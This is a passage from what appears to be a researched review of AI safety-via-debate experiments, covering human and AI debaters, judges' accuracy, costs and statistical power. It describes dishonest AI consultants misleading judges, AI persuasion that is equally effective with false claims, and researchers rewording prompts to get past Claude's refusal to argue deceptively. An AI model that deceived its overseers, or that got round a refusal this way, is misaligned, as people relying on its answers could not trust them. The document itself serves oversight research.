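This argument is incomplete because the researchers studied only the debates that judges got wrong, which is where an honest debater's mistakes show up. A dishonest debater's mistakes would mostly be in the 130 debates that judges got right. If a better liar could have won some of those, the 84% figure is too optimistic. Michael and colleagues acknowledged this, and said that such mistakes were hard to find because someone would have to invent a better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it. Irving and Askell had worried about the same problem in 2019.

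The researchers did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, although the OpenAI team had encountered them in physics. A debater who has the whole story can usually look up whether a claim about it is true, so this result is weak evidence about subjects in which even experts cannot find the mistake in an argument.

A few errors came from the questions. One question asked for the specialties of the Red and Green Doctors in a story, with "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown" as the options. In the story, they practise medicine and surgery. One debater pointed this out, then had to argue about what the question writer must have been thinking. The judge chose the official answer, "Unknown", with 60% confidence.

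### Who the judges were

The same 19 people debated and judged, though no one judged more than one question about the same story. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, each with at least a year of competitive experience. Six were on the research team, and three of them had also debated competitively. The last was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning and argumentation.

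The judges were "trained" in a limited sense. Most were experienced competitive debaters, and after every session all learned the correct answer and filled in a form about what had gone well or badly. They also discussed failed sessions as a group. Michael and colleagues recommended that future experiments include calibration training, in which people practise matching their confidence to their accuracy.

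This practice may have taught judges about this particular experiment as well as about weighing evidence. They knew how the question writers worked, what kinds of mistakes the questions contained and how their colleagues tended to lie. A judge meeting an unfamiliar debater on an unfamiliar subject would have none of these advantages.

### Objections and robustness tests

Some readers thought the researchers had described a weak result too favourably. Of the accuracy comparisons between debate and consultancy, only the one with human debaters was significant, at p = 0.04. The researchers had not corrected for multiple comparisons, and the usual correction for the six possible comparisons among the four conditions would have made this result non-significant. The same counts also give a p-value of about 0.06 with the continuity correction that some statistical software applies by default.

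The researchers replied that human debate against human consultancy was their main comparison, and the one where they had expected a difference. They thought consultancy was a fairly strong baseline, since a persistent judge could question the adviser for as long as necessary. They also wished they had more data, which was slow to collect. If they did single out this comparison in advance, correcting for all six comparisons is too strict, but the interval still reaches down to about zero.

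Another reason to doubt the result is that researchers took part in the experiment. Everyone could see whether a session was a debate or a consultancy, and the researchers knew which result would support the method. The two most accurate judges of human debates, who both co-wrote the study, got all 36 of theirs right. One of them took this as a sign that more careful judging could raise accuracy in debates to at least 90%.

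A judge with average accuracy would have only about one chance in 450 of getting all 36 debates right, so luck is an unlikely explanation, even given that these were the two best records. But without these two judges' debates, overall debate accuracy falls from 84% to about 80%. A fair comparison would also leave out their consultancies, in which they were less accurate.

Michael and colleagues tested whether differences between judges could explain the result. They fitted a statistical model in which each judge has an overall skill level that can vary between conditions. The difference between human debate and human consultancy remained significant, but only just (p = 0.0487). The published coefficients imply that a typical judge would be about 86% accurate in debates and 75% accurate in consultancies.

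They also checked whether a few easy or hard stories were driving the results. Each story had nearly three human debates on average, and some questions were debated more than once. Results for the same story varied about as much as results overall, which suggests that the choice of story made little difference. If the story largely determined whether the judge was right, results for the same story would have varied much less. With so few debates per story, this check could easily miss a moderate effect.

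Neither test fully accounts for the order in which the researchers collected the data. Debates began in February 2023, but the researchers developed consultancy only in June and added GPT-4 in July, and the group of participants changed over those months. By summer the judges had more general practice, which should have helped them in consultancies, but they had spent months judging debates and were still learning how to question a consultant. The resulting bias could favor either debate or consultancy, and the model did not adjust for the date or for who was debating.

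The comparison also changes two things at once, because a debate lets the judge hear a case for both answers and lets each side attack the other. Michael and colleagues did not test two consultants defending opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. In the 2024 self-play study of AI debaters, that arrangement closed most of the gap between debate and a single consultant. But in Elasky and colleagues' preliminary tests on programming problems, adding a second consultant made no detectable difference with one pair of models and made the judge less accurate with another. In those tests, each consultant defended its own solution and another AI model judged.

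A later experiment supports the idea that people learn little from a lone adviser who may be lying. In Carro and colleagues' study of unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, human judges were right 51.3% of the time before talking to an AI consultant and 48.8% afterwards, which is not a reliable change. Debate did improve their accuracy. The 2023 judges did much better with a single human consultant, but they could demand verified quotations from a story that contained the answer.

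## What each protocol cost in recruitment, training and piloting

Michael and colleagues took seven months to collect 250 human debates and consultancies. Parrish and colleagues collected about 13,000 judgements for their one-round study in 2022, at roughly 43 cents each. Much of this difference comes from how often experimenters can reuse an argument. In the one-round format, any number of judges can read what two writers wrote about a question. In an open-length debate, the judge's questions change what the debaters write, so two people have to argue again for every new judgement.

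The three New York University studies also found and paid their participants differently:

| | One round, 2022 | Two rounds, 2022 | Open length, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers or debaters | 14 freelancers, from 112 applicants | 10 or 12 freelancers, from 32 applicants | 19 university employees |
| Judges | 194 crowd workers, from 400 tested | 16 freelancers, from 144 applicants | The same 19 people |
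| Pay for arguing | $18 per story, plus an average bonus of $7.43 | $18 per story, plus an average bonus of $7.20 | Not published |
| Pay for judging | 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents if right | Bonuses from −60 to +60 cents per answer, base pay not published | Hourly, rate not published |

### Testing writers and judges for the one-round study

Parrish and colleagues advertised the writing job on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. They invited 26 of the 112 applicants to take a test and paid $36 to each of the 24 who finished. These applicants studied a story with ten model arguments, then read a new story and wrote ten arguments of their own. Two researchers scored each submission on how convincing the arguments were, how useful the snippets were, and how closely a judge would need to read, because judges would have little time. Parrish and colleagues hired the best 14 applicants.

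The writers spent about an hour on each story and earned about $21 an hour after Upwork's fees. Most of that was fixed pay. They also earned 10 cents for each pilot judge who chose a correct answer they had defended, and 50 cents for each who chose an incorrect one. Five pilot judges read each pair of arguments. If those judges were right 70% of the time, an honest argument earned its writer an average bonus of 35 cents and a dishonest one earned 75 cents. The larger bonus gave writers a reason to argue well for incorrect answers.

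To judge in the main experiment, workers on Mechanical Turk needed at least 5,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rate. They also took a ten-minute reading test, with two questions on each of five short passages. They earned $2 for taking the test and another $1 for passing. Of the 400 people who took it, 249 passed the 90% threshold, and 194 of them went on to judge.

While the writers were still working, a smaller pool of judges read their arguments. To qualify, judges took a harder test, in which they read a 3,500-word passage and answered 15 questions about it for $5, plus $3 if they passed. Of the 140 who took it, 77 passed, and 68 of those completed at least 24 timed judging tasks with more attention checks than usual. Parrish and colleagues accepted the 57 who missed no more than one check and did better than chance in at least two of the three conditions. Fifty-five took part,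 and 42 stayed for all three rounds.

Using this second pool for feedback and for the time-limit trials saved the main judges for the experiment itself.

### A rough bill for the one-round dataset

Parrish and colleagues published their pay rates but no total, so the estimate below is this report's own. It assumes two writers worked on every story, since each writer defended only one answer per question. It also assumes judges were right 70% of the time, which makes the average payment 43 cents. For the pilot, it assumes the same rates and five judges per question in each condition, as the published chart of pilot results implies.

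| Item | Calculation | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 112 stories × 2 writers × $25.43 | $5,700 |
| Main judging | 1,472 questions × 3 conditions × 3 judges × $0.43 | $5,700 |
| Pilot judging | 1,472 questions × 3 conditions × 5 judges × $0.43 | $9,500 |
| Testing writers | 24 × $36 | $900 |
| Testing main judges | 400 × $2, plus 249 × $1 | $1,000 |
| Testing pilot judges | 140 × $5, plus 77 × $3 and 57 × $3 | $1,100 |
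| Total | | $23,900 |

The total comes to about $16 per question. Pilot judging is the largest cost, although the pilot judgements don't count towards the main result. If only five pilot judges saw each question across all conditions, pilot judging would cost about $3,200 and the total would fall to about $17,600.

The estimate leaves out Amazon's fees, the attention checks, the pilot judges' timed trial and the paid survey. It also leaves out arguments that the researchers paid for but did not publish, some about questions that turned out to be ambiguous and others about stories in QuALITY's private test set. The largest omission is probably the time the researchers spent grading applicants, building the websites and analysing the results.

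Parrish and colleagues could have doubled the number of judgements in the main experiment for about another $5,700, because the arguments already existed.

### Fewer people for the two-round study

The second 2022 study reused those arguments, so Parrish and colleagues had to pay only for rebuttals and new judgements. They received proposals from 32 writers and invited 15 to a paid test, which 14 completed. Each wrote 15 rebuttals about one story, and two graders scored them from 1 to 5. A rebuttal got full marks for answering the argument only if it identified a relevant weakness and gave evidence for it. The paper reports hiring the ten best writers in its main text but twelve in its appendix.

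The writers earned $18 per story, as before. They also received a bonus of 20 cents for each judge who chose a correct answer they had defended, and 75 cents for each who chose an incorrect one or abstained. The researchers estimated that the writers earned about $20 an hour.

Writers worked in two rounds, and after the first they could see how many of three pilot judges had sided with each rebuttal. The researchers counted only the answers that judges gave after seeing the story, so writers learned what persuaded people who could check the text.

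Parrish and colleagues recruited judges from Upwork this time, because they wanted people who would finish a whole batch of tasks. Applicants wrote a few sentences on whether logic or evidence is more helpful in assessing an argument, and a short persuasive story about their favourite fruit. The researchers rated 56 of the 144 applicants as strong candidates. They hired the 32 with the most relevant work experience, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors. After the pilot, they kept the half who performed better.

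Sixteen of the 144 applicants (11%) were selected as judges. In the one-round study, 62% of the people who took the main judging test passed.

Judges in the pilot waited days to find out how they had done, while judges in the main experiment saw their bonus after each question. The survey about abstaining cost another $5 for each of the 28 judges who answered it. Parrish and colleagues published every bonus on the seven-point scale but no base pay for judges, so we can't make a cost estimate like the one above for this study.

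Samuel Bowman co-authored all three studies. In *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (2022), an online post about the one-round study, he later called the two-round study a quick way to test whether longer debates on this task would work. The result was negative, but the group went on to build a much more expensive experiment that drew its questions from the same source.

### What the pilots changed

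That experiment began with pilots in autumn 2022, in which the researchers debated and judged among themselves to find out which rules worked. They then recruited members of the university's debate team for full trials.

In some early debates, the judge could not speak, and the two debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. Michael and colleagues found that the judge's silence left debaters unable to tell whether they had refuted a point to the judge's satisfaction, so an opponent could draw them into arguing about it again. It also sometimes left judges confused about something basic that neither debater had thought to explain.

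These debates also often ended too early because honest debaters overestimated how convincing their case was to someone who had not read the story. In the invented story about Mara, Ana knows the hangar holds a full crate of power cells and may think one quotation about it settles the question. Cora may still wonder whether the cells fit the heaters. If Cora cannot ask, Ana may agree to end the debate just before making the point that would have persuaded Cora.

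The researchers therefore let the judge ask questions and decide when to end the debate. Irving had also concluded by 2022 that keeping the judge silent was a mistake. Some debates still ended early after the change.

The researchers also used the pilots to set the length limits. When debaters were allowed more than 750 characters per statement, they did not always use the extra space. With less space, they sometimes struggled to make a complete argument. Michael and colleagues warned that other kinds of question might need different limits.

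The researchers reported these observations without accuracy figures or the number of pilot debates, so the pilots show why they chose each rule but not how much any rule improved the judges' decisions.

The appendix on the pilots also describes trials of consultancy and GPT-4. These were added to the main experiment only in June and July 2023, so some of this piloting may have happened after the main debates began.

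Teams can also end a project after piloting, before its most expensive stage. A later project at New York University asked people with no programming experience to judge AI debates about code. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, the team dropped that version of the project after two pilots, mainly because the AI models did not argue well enough for wrong answers to easy questions.

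### Software, scheduling and practice in 2023

An open-length debate needs a website that can manage three people at once. Michael led development of the platform, with help from a co-author and two others. It had to enforce the rules, calculate scores, and hide participants' names from one another until they had filled in the feedback form.

Participants could log in and take a turn whenever they liked, so a debate could stretch over days. In the published debate about Pashkov, the judge admits overlooking something and writes, "not sure where I was mentally last week". To reduce the gaps between turns, the researchers asked participants to work at set times each week.

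Each participant could judge only one debate per story, and none if they had already read the story. The researchers usually had two or three people read each story and debate several questions about it, while the others each judged one debate. This spread the reading time over several debates, but nobody could discuss a story openly until everyone had finished with it, which delayed the group's feedback.

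Michael and colleagues wrote that their experiment took "nearly a full year" from the first pilots to final results, which they blamed on the complexity of the design, engineering and logistics. By comparison, the group had published its second null result six months after its first.

The debaters did not have to pass a test like the one for the 2022 writers. Michael said the group hired "half of the NYU debate team". Bowman said in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that law students would also have been suitable, since competitive debating is not quite the same task as the experiment. Debaters were easy to hire because they were excited about the project, and they came in for several hours a week over several months.

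Bowman described the rewards for doing well as "cookies and praise". Without a published wage or count of hours, nobody outside the project can work out what a session cost. Six of the seven authors also debated and judged, and a wage bill for the hired debaters would not include the authors' time.

The researchers built practice into the design by giving feedback after each session and holding regular group meetings. They wanted to see how people would debate and judge once they had worked out good strategies, but they could not collect enough data to let those strategies develop slowly. They acknowledged that judges might not get such feedback in real use, where nobody may know the correct answer.

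Participants already had a lot of experience with human debates when the regular meetings began, so the meetings dealt mostly with consultancy and GPT-4. If the coaching worked, it raised accuracy more in the baseline than in debates, which would have reduced debate's measured advantage.

### What 250 sessions can detect

The price of these richer sessions was a small sample. By the usual convention, an experiment can reliably detect a difference if it has an 80% chance of finding it significant at the 5% level. For two percentages, this requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, where the standard error is

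√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracies in the two conditions, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sessions. With 96 consultancies at 74% and 154 debates at 88%, the standard error is 5.2 points. The smallest gain the 2023 study could reliably detect was therefore between 14 and 15 points, more than the ten points it found.

If debate's true advantage was ten points, a study of this size had only about an even chance of detecting it. Detecting it reliably would have required about 260 sessions in each condition, roughly twice as many in total as the researchers collected.

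Significant effects from small samples also tend to be exaggerated. With this sample size, the measured gap had to be at least about ten points to be significant. If the true gain were five points, only about one such study in seven would find a significant advantage for debate, and each of those would report roughly twice the true gain or more. The 2023 figure isn't necessarily too high, but a repeat of the experiment could easily find a smaller gain.

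The researchers would have needed about 1,100 sessions in each condition, nine times as many as they had, to reliably detect a five-point gain over 74%. They collected 413 sessions in seven months, including those with GPT-4. At that rate, the 2,200 sessions needed for two conditions would take more than three years.

By the same formula, the one-round study could detect a difference as small as about 2.7 points, though the true threshold is somewhat higher because its judgements were not independent. It could therefore detect a small benefit from a simple procedure. The 2023 study tested a complicated procedure on a much smaller scale, so it could detect only a large benefit.

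Experimenters can get more judgements from each expensive debate if the judges do not take part. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues studied persuasion by having a language model compete against 20 experienced human debaters. They held 100 six-turn debates and collected five independent ratings of each. Five ratings of one debate provide less information than ratings of five separate debates, because a weak argument affects them all. They are still much cheaper to collect, but the raters cannot question the debaters, which the 2023 pilots had found judges needed to do.

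### Better judges and narrower conclusions

Experimenters learn little about debate when it fails with people who rush or misread the question, which is partly why the OpenAI team stopped using crowd workers in 2019. When judges are careful and have had time to practise, a failure is more likely to come from the protocol or the questions.

The 2023 result shows that debate can work with a small group of articulate people at one university, most of them experienced in judging arguments, but not whether it would work with the 194 crowd workers of the one-round study. Irving and Askell had guessed that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms those below it. If they are right, an experiment with only strong judges cannot locate the threshold, though it can show that some people are above it.

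The value of selecting judges also depends on how much they differ. In Michael and colleagues' statistical model, a typical judge is right in about 86% of human debates. Their published estimate of how much judges vary implies that a judge one standard deviation better would be right about 90% of the time, and one standard deviation worse about 79%. Choosing better judges could therefore raise accuracy by several points, which is substantial compared with the ten-point gap between debate and consultancy. The estimate is rough because it comes from 19 people who judged an average of about eight human debates each.

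Picking judges by their past scores is less effective than those figures suggest. In 2023, every judge in the top half was right in at least 90% of their human debates. But a judge whose true accuracy is 84% has about a one in four chance of judging eight out of eight debates correctly. Some of the top judges were probably lucky and would do worse in their next eight debates.

Neither the one-round study nor the two-round pilot used a selection test designed to pick judges who are good at learning from a debate about something they cannot look up. The main judges in the one-round study passed a test of careful reading, which did not require them to weigh one argument against another. The two-round pilot favoured judges who could find the answer in the story themselves. The 2023 researchers came closer to selecting for skill at learning from debate by hiring experienced debaters, though they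 did not measure that skill before hiring them.

A narrow pool of judges may be acceptable if debate is used only to train AI systems. Michael and colleagues proposed hiring skilled judges without expertise in the subject and using their decisions to train an AI judge. Debate would not have to work for the general public under this scheme, but the hired judges would have to stay accurate on new subjects, and the 2023 study tested judges on only one kind of question.

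Debate would also need far more of people's time. Michael expects it to require many participants and an investment similar to what companies already spend on collecting human ratings to train AI assistants. Bowman found the 2023 result reassuring but also worrying, because after months of intensive work with motivated people, judges were still confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of questions.

Recruiting judges may be harder outside reading comprehension. Almost anyone can judge a debate about an obscure science fiction story, because the experimenter only has to hide the text. A debate about medicine needs judges who can follow a medical argument but do not already know the answer. Michael and colleagues pointed out that judges become more familiar with a subject as they work, so the experimenter has to keep finding new questions or new people.

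## Later trials with human judges and AI debaters

AI debaters remove the slowest part of the 2023 debate experiments, because models do not have to be recruited, coached or scheduled. They can also argue both sides of every question as many times as needed. Experimenters can give both sides the same model and instructions, so that neither answer gets the better debater. But people still have to read the debates. For *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) collected 6,476 human judgements, which took more than a thousand hours, an average of more than nine minutes each.

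### The hidden story again, with three fixed rounds

As in the 2023 study, Khan and colleagues took their questions from the hard part of QuALITY and never showed judges the story. But every debate lasted exactly three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote at the same time, up to 150 words each. A consultant could write 300 words per round, so a judge read at most 900 words of argument under either protocol. Software marked the quotations that matched the story, and judges were told to trust only those.

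GPT-4 had argued poorly in 2023. Khan and colleagues used a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, and had it write 16 drafts of each argument. They then prompted the same model to pick the draft it predicted a judge would find most persuasive.

Debate and consultancy each had two forms. In the interactive form, the judge could comment or ask questions after each round, as in 2023. In the static form, the judge only read a finished transcript and chose an answer. A consultancy needs someone to question the consultant, so GPT-4 Turbo did this in the static form. Static debates save effort in the same way the 2022 studies mainly did, by letting several judges read the same transcript.

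The researchers recruited 30 judges through Pareto, a referral-based service, and kept 21 after a training phase. They chose the 21 by how often judges agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions. They did not select on accuracy, since someone supervising a very capable AI system would have no answer key. The judges practised for five weeks on seven batches of questions. Each then received 47 test questions over four weeks, with no feedback, so they could not keep learning from the official answers as the 2023 judges had.

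Judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so people could guess some answers without the text, and debate raised accuracy 28 points above the 60% baseline. Pang and colleagues' readers, who had the full text, had scored 89% on hard questions. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly, so they expected readers with the full text to score above 89% on them.

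Debate's ten-point lead over consultancy is the same size as the one Michael and colleagues found with human debaters, but it is based on more data. Khan and colleagues collected 953 judgements across all conditions in the test phase. The lead was significant in the static form (p = 0.001) and only just significant in the interactive form (p = 0.048).

Judges were equally accurate in static and interactive debates. This surprised the researchers, who had expected judges to use questions to steer a debate towards whatever they were unsure about. It also seems at odds with the pilots at New York University, where silent judges had ended up confused. Both findings could hold, however, because Khan and colleagues' debaters were AI models, which may make less use of a judge's question than a skilled person would.

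Judges in debates tended to be underconfident. In static debates, they were at least 75% sure on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. If their overall accuracy was 88%, they were right on about 77% of the rest. Someone using debate could accept the confident verdicts and get a second opinion on the others.

When judges chose the wrong answer in a debate, it was usually because the honest debater argued weakly, mostly by choosing poor quotations. In consultancies, it was usually because the judge failed to get the key quotations out of a dishonest consultant. Michael and colleagues had found the same two leading causes with human debaters and consultants.

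Khan and colleagues expected debate to depend on evidence the judge can trust, such as the verified quotations. They also noted that training had made their models tend towards honesty, so the results might not hold for a model that deceives well.

### Coding questions for people who cannot code

The coding project at New York University tested whether debate would still help a judge who lacked both the information and the skill to follow the subject. The team hired five non-programmers, all of whom had judged in Khan and colleagues' experiments.

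Each question showed a short function, an input and two possible outputs, one of them correct. GPT-4 wrote the wrong output to look plausible. The judge could see all the code and search the web. AI models served as the debaters and consultants.

One function counted the even and odd palindromes (numbers that read the same backwards) below a given limit. For a limit of 12, the options were 4 even and 6 odd, or 10 even and 2 odd. A programmer would see how the loop works, but a non-programmer could still rule out the second option, because it adds up to twelve palindromes and only eleven whole numbers lie between 0 and 12.

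In each of the two pilots, every judge did two debates and two consultancies on the same four questions, for a total of ten debates and ten consultancies per pilot. One verdict could therefore change the accuracy of either method by ten percentage points, which was debate's entire lead over consultancy in the reading experiments. The pilots could show whether the set-up worked, but they were too small to show whether debate beat consultancy.

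The first pilot did not work because GPT-4 Turbo defended wrong answers to easy questions so badly that judges saw through it. One question was how many sentences in "Hello world" begin with the word "I". The consultant had to defend the answer 1, and claimed that the function applied an "abstract" and "metaphorical" reading of how sentences begin. The judge took the vagueness as a sign of lying. In a debate about palindromes, the dishonest debater called its own answer implausible. Another judge worked through the code step by step, so there was hardly any expertise gap on that question.

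For the second pilot, the team chose much harder questions and switched to Claude 3 Opus, a model from Anthropic. Claude refused to help if its instructions hinted at lying, so the team removed every mention of misleading the judge. They also gave each model a written trace of the program's steps. For the dishonest side, another copy of Claude altered the trace to fit the wrong answer. The traces helped a little, but the models still made obvious mistakes, such as one consultant's claim that 14 is less than 5.

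Honest models made mistakes too. In one consultancy, an unsure judge sided with the consultant because, however the judge phrased the question, it cited the same four values that the program had supposedly calculated. The consultant's answer was right, but working through the code by hand shows that one of the values was wrong. The judge had treated consistency as a sign of truth, but a dishonest model could be just as consistent.

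The team did not regard the outcome as evidence against debate. They considered an experiment valid only if a dishonest consultant could often fool the judge, since otherwise debate has nothing to improve. Judges in their consultancies were too accurate to meet this condition. The team thought that a model without safety training, or one trained to argue for wrong answers, might make a valid experiment possible.

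The pilots did not settle whether debate's advantage holds when the gap in skill is wider, but they showed that hard questions alone do not make a good test. The judge could catch the liar on easy code, and neither debater was reliable on hard code.

### Claims that judges already believed or doubted

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on judges who already had firm opinions about the topic, as many people do about masks and vaccines but nobody does about Pashkov and the Cubans.

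The researchers selected 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses and bacteria less well than surgical masks. From 650 candidates on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, they chose 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 with sceptical views.

A judge first marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence rating. OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued in three rounds, either as two opposed debaters or as a single consultant. In both formats, the AI could cite reference sources and the judge could ask questions. The judge then answered again. The researchers kept 448 debates and 448 consultancies, which took about 11 minutes each.

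| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

The lead was significant overall (p < 0.01) and among mainstream judges, but not among sceptical judges (p = 0.2). The final version of the study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, also covers claims about climate change, and its abstract gives debate's advantage over consultancy as 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The 10-point advantage was on COVID-19 claims, so the advantage on climate claims was presumably smaller.

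Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges, although Rahman and colleagues describe the benefit as greatest for people with mainstream beliefs. The groups differed in their response to consultancy, or advice from a single adviser, which made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate.

Most of the loss in accuracy came from sessions in which a judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it. Mainstream judges gave up the right answer in 46 of 76 such sessions, and sceptical judges in 25 of 64. People who accept the scientific consensus may be more willing to trust an adviser who cites scientific papers, but that is a guess. The difference between the groups may also be partly due to chance, since a direct test of whether debate's advantage depended on the judge's beliefs found no significant effect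 (p = 0.13).

In this experiment, unlike in the coding pilots, dishonest consultants could fool people. Judges finished with the right answer in 84% of sessions with a truthful consultant and 37% of sessions with an untruthful one, according to the published counts. GPT-4 had seldom fooled judges in 2023. The subject matter and judges differ too much for a close comparison, but a false AI adviser was evidently no longer easy to catch. The baseline may still make debate look better than it is, because the consultant could not choose which answer to defend, as it can in the version Elasky and colleagues prefer.

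Even with debate, judges were poor at knowing how far to trust their own judgment. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after reading a debate and 0.335 after questioning a consultant. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25, which is slightly worse than the debate score and considerably better than the consultancy score.

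The two protocols also had the same number of sessions but not the same number of judges. Participants averaged 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates each, which implies that all 68 judged consultancies but only about 51 judged debates. Initial accuracy was similar in both sets of sessions, so this difference probably did not produce the ten-point lead. But the 448 debates are not independent tests, because the same people judged several each.

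### Unfamiliar technologies, one debate per judge

Carro and colleagues' 2026 trial avoids that last difficulty because each judge saw only one session. With 507 people in five experiments, it had the most judges of these trials. It used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and did not use hidden text.

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules). The judges were recruited on Prolific and were not experts in these fields. The debaters' advantage over them came from what Claude knew and how well it argued, rather than from a privileged source they could quote. This is closer to the gap that the coding trial had tried to create.

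Among people who judged alone, the gain in accuracy corresponds to a rise from 38 to 53 right answers out of 92 after the debate. The change was significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). But this group started below 50% on a two-way choice, so switching to random guessing would also have improved its accuracy. The score after the debate, 53 out of 92, is not reliably better than chance.

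More data from the same trial make chance a less likely explanation. Another group of judges read a debate alone before discussing it with others, and 63.0% were right before the discussion. Across both groups, about 220 people, Carro and colleagues report 61.3% accuracy, which would be very unlikely if the debates gave judges no useful information.

Whether debate beat consultancy is less certain. Accuracy rose significantly after debate and did not rise after consultancy, but that alone does not show that the two conditions differ. The published percentages are consistent with 39 correct answers out of 80 after consultancy. Final accuracy was therefore about 9 points higher with debate than with consultancy, with a rough 95% interval from 6 points lower to 24 points higher.

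The study's more unusual contribution is its analysis of what happens when several people judge the same debate. The voting and weighted voting figures in the table are recalculated from judgements people had already made, and are percentages of groups rather than individuals.

| Procedure | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
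| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion between one person and two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

The gains for single judges and for both kinds of vote were significant after correction, but the other gains were not. Discussion did not measurably improve on the conclusions people had reached alone from the debate. Voting did about as well as simple probability would suggest. If three people each have a 60% chance of being right and decide independently, their majority will be right about 65% of the time. Adding a second and third judge takes little extra work when the transcript already exists.

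Judges were again more accurate when they were more confident. When Carro and colleagues kept only the answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the answers met that standard. Khan and colleagues' judges had reached 94% accuracy with nearly two-thirds of their answers kept.

In another experiment, judges read a debate on one question and then answered a related one. For example, a judge who thought supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed might read a debate about American policy in the 1970s, then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. The second question should be easier if the judge had learned from the debate that such aircraft carried passengers. Accuracy on the related questions was 58.4%, with a 95% interval from 49% to 67%. Because that interval includes the 50%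 expected from guessing, judges may have applied what they learned or may have been guessing.

Accuracy after these debates was far below Khan and colleagues' 88%, even though the debater was stronger. Possible reasons are that the judges had no training, did not take part in the debate, read at most 600 words and had no verified quotations, which Khan and colleagues had thought essential. A judge who cannot check a disputed fact, such as whether an aircraft carried passengers, has to choose between two fluent debaters by how convincing they sound.

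### Persuasive models and accurate judges

In writing, AI models now argue at least as persuasively as skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI models and human persuaders tried to change someone's mind in a text conversation.

The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the political issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. The people they talked to rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters moved people 8.3 points towards the assigned position. AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

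Hackenburg and colleagues then invited the debaters back. Forty-three of them spent eight hours practising against the AI, reading its instructions and seeing what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

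The weak AI debaters of 2023 are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do. Without restrictions, the AI averaged 294 words per message and replied almost at once. The gap between it and the coached debaters closed only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, at about 55 words and a minute and a half per message. Debate protocols already limit the length of each statement, so in a debate a current model may be closer to matching the best human debaters than to surpassing them.

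These conversations measured persuasion on policy questions, which have no official answer, and the persuader had no opponent. They resemble consultancy more than debate, and they do not show how often a judge would pick the truth. Discouragingly, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

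Better debaters could make a judge more accurate or less. Khan and colleagues rated their debaters on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If the honest debater's rating is H and the dishonest debater's is D, the honest debater's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((D − H)/400)).

The honest debater's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two debaters' ratings. With a lead of 100 points, the honest debater wins 64% of the time, whether the ratings are 100 and 0 or 1,100 and 1,000. As debaters become more skilled, judges become more accurate only if the added skill helps the honest side more than the dishonest one. It helped the honest side more in Khan and colleagues' tests with AI judges, while more persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had no honest and dishonest sides to compare.

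Even a persuasive model may argue poorly for something it takes to be false. With AI models as judges, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models persuaded better when they defended positions they already held. Carro and colleagues were still guarding against this in 2026, when they required each of two copies of Claude to keep to one consistent view of the topic throughout. They worried that the copies, trained to be truthful, would otherwise drift into saying the same thing in different words. If a model argues weakly for false answers, judges will look more accurate than they would be against a model that argues equally well for true and false ones.

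## Which changes explain the move from null to positive results

The table below compares the main protocols. The last column covers the 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, which closely followed the 2023 study but used AI debaters.

| | OpenAI physics debates, 2019–2020 | One round, 2022 | Two rounds, 2022 | Open length, 2023 | AI debaters, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge sees | The debate | Passage for 90 seconds, snippets, arguments | Passage for five minutes per judgment, snippets, arguments | Snippets and arguments | Snippets and arguments |
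| Rounds | Several | 1 | 2 | Judge decides (average 2.7) | 3 |
| Judge questions | In some versions | No | No | Yes | In the interactive form |
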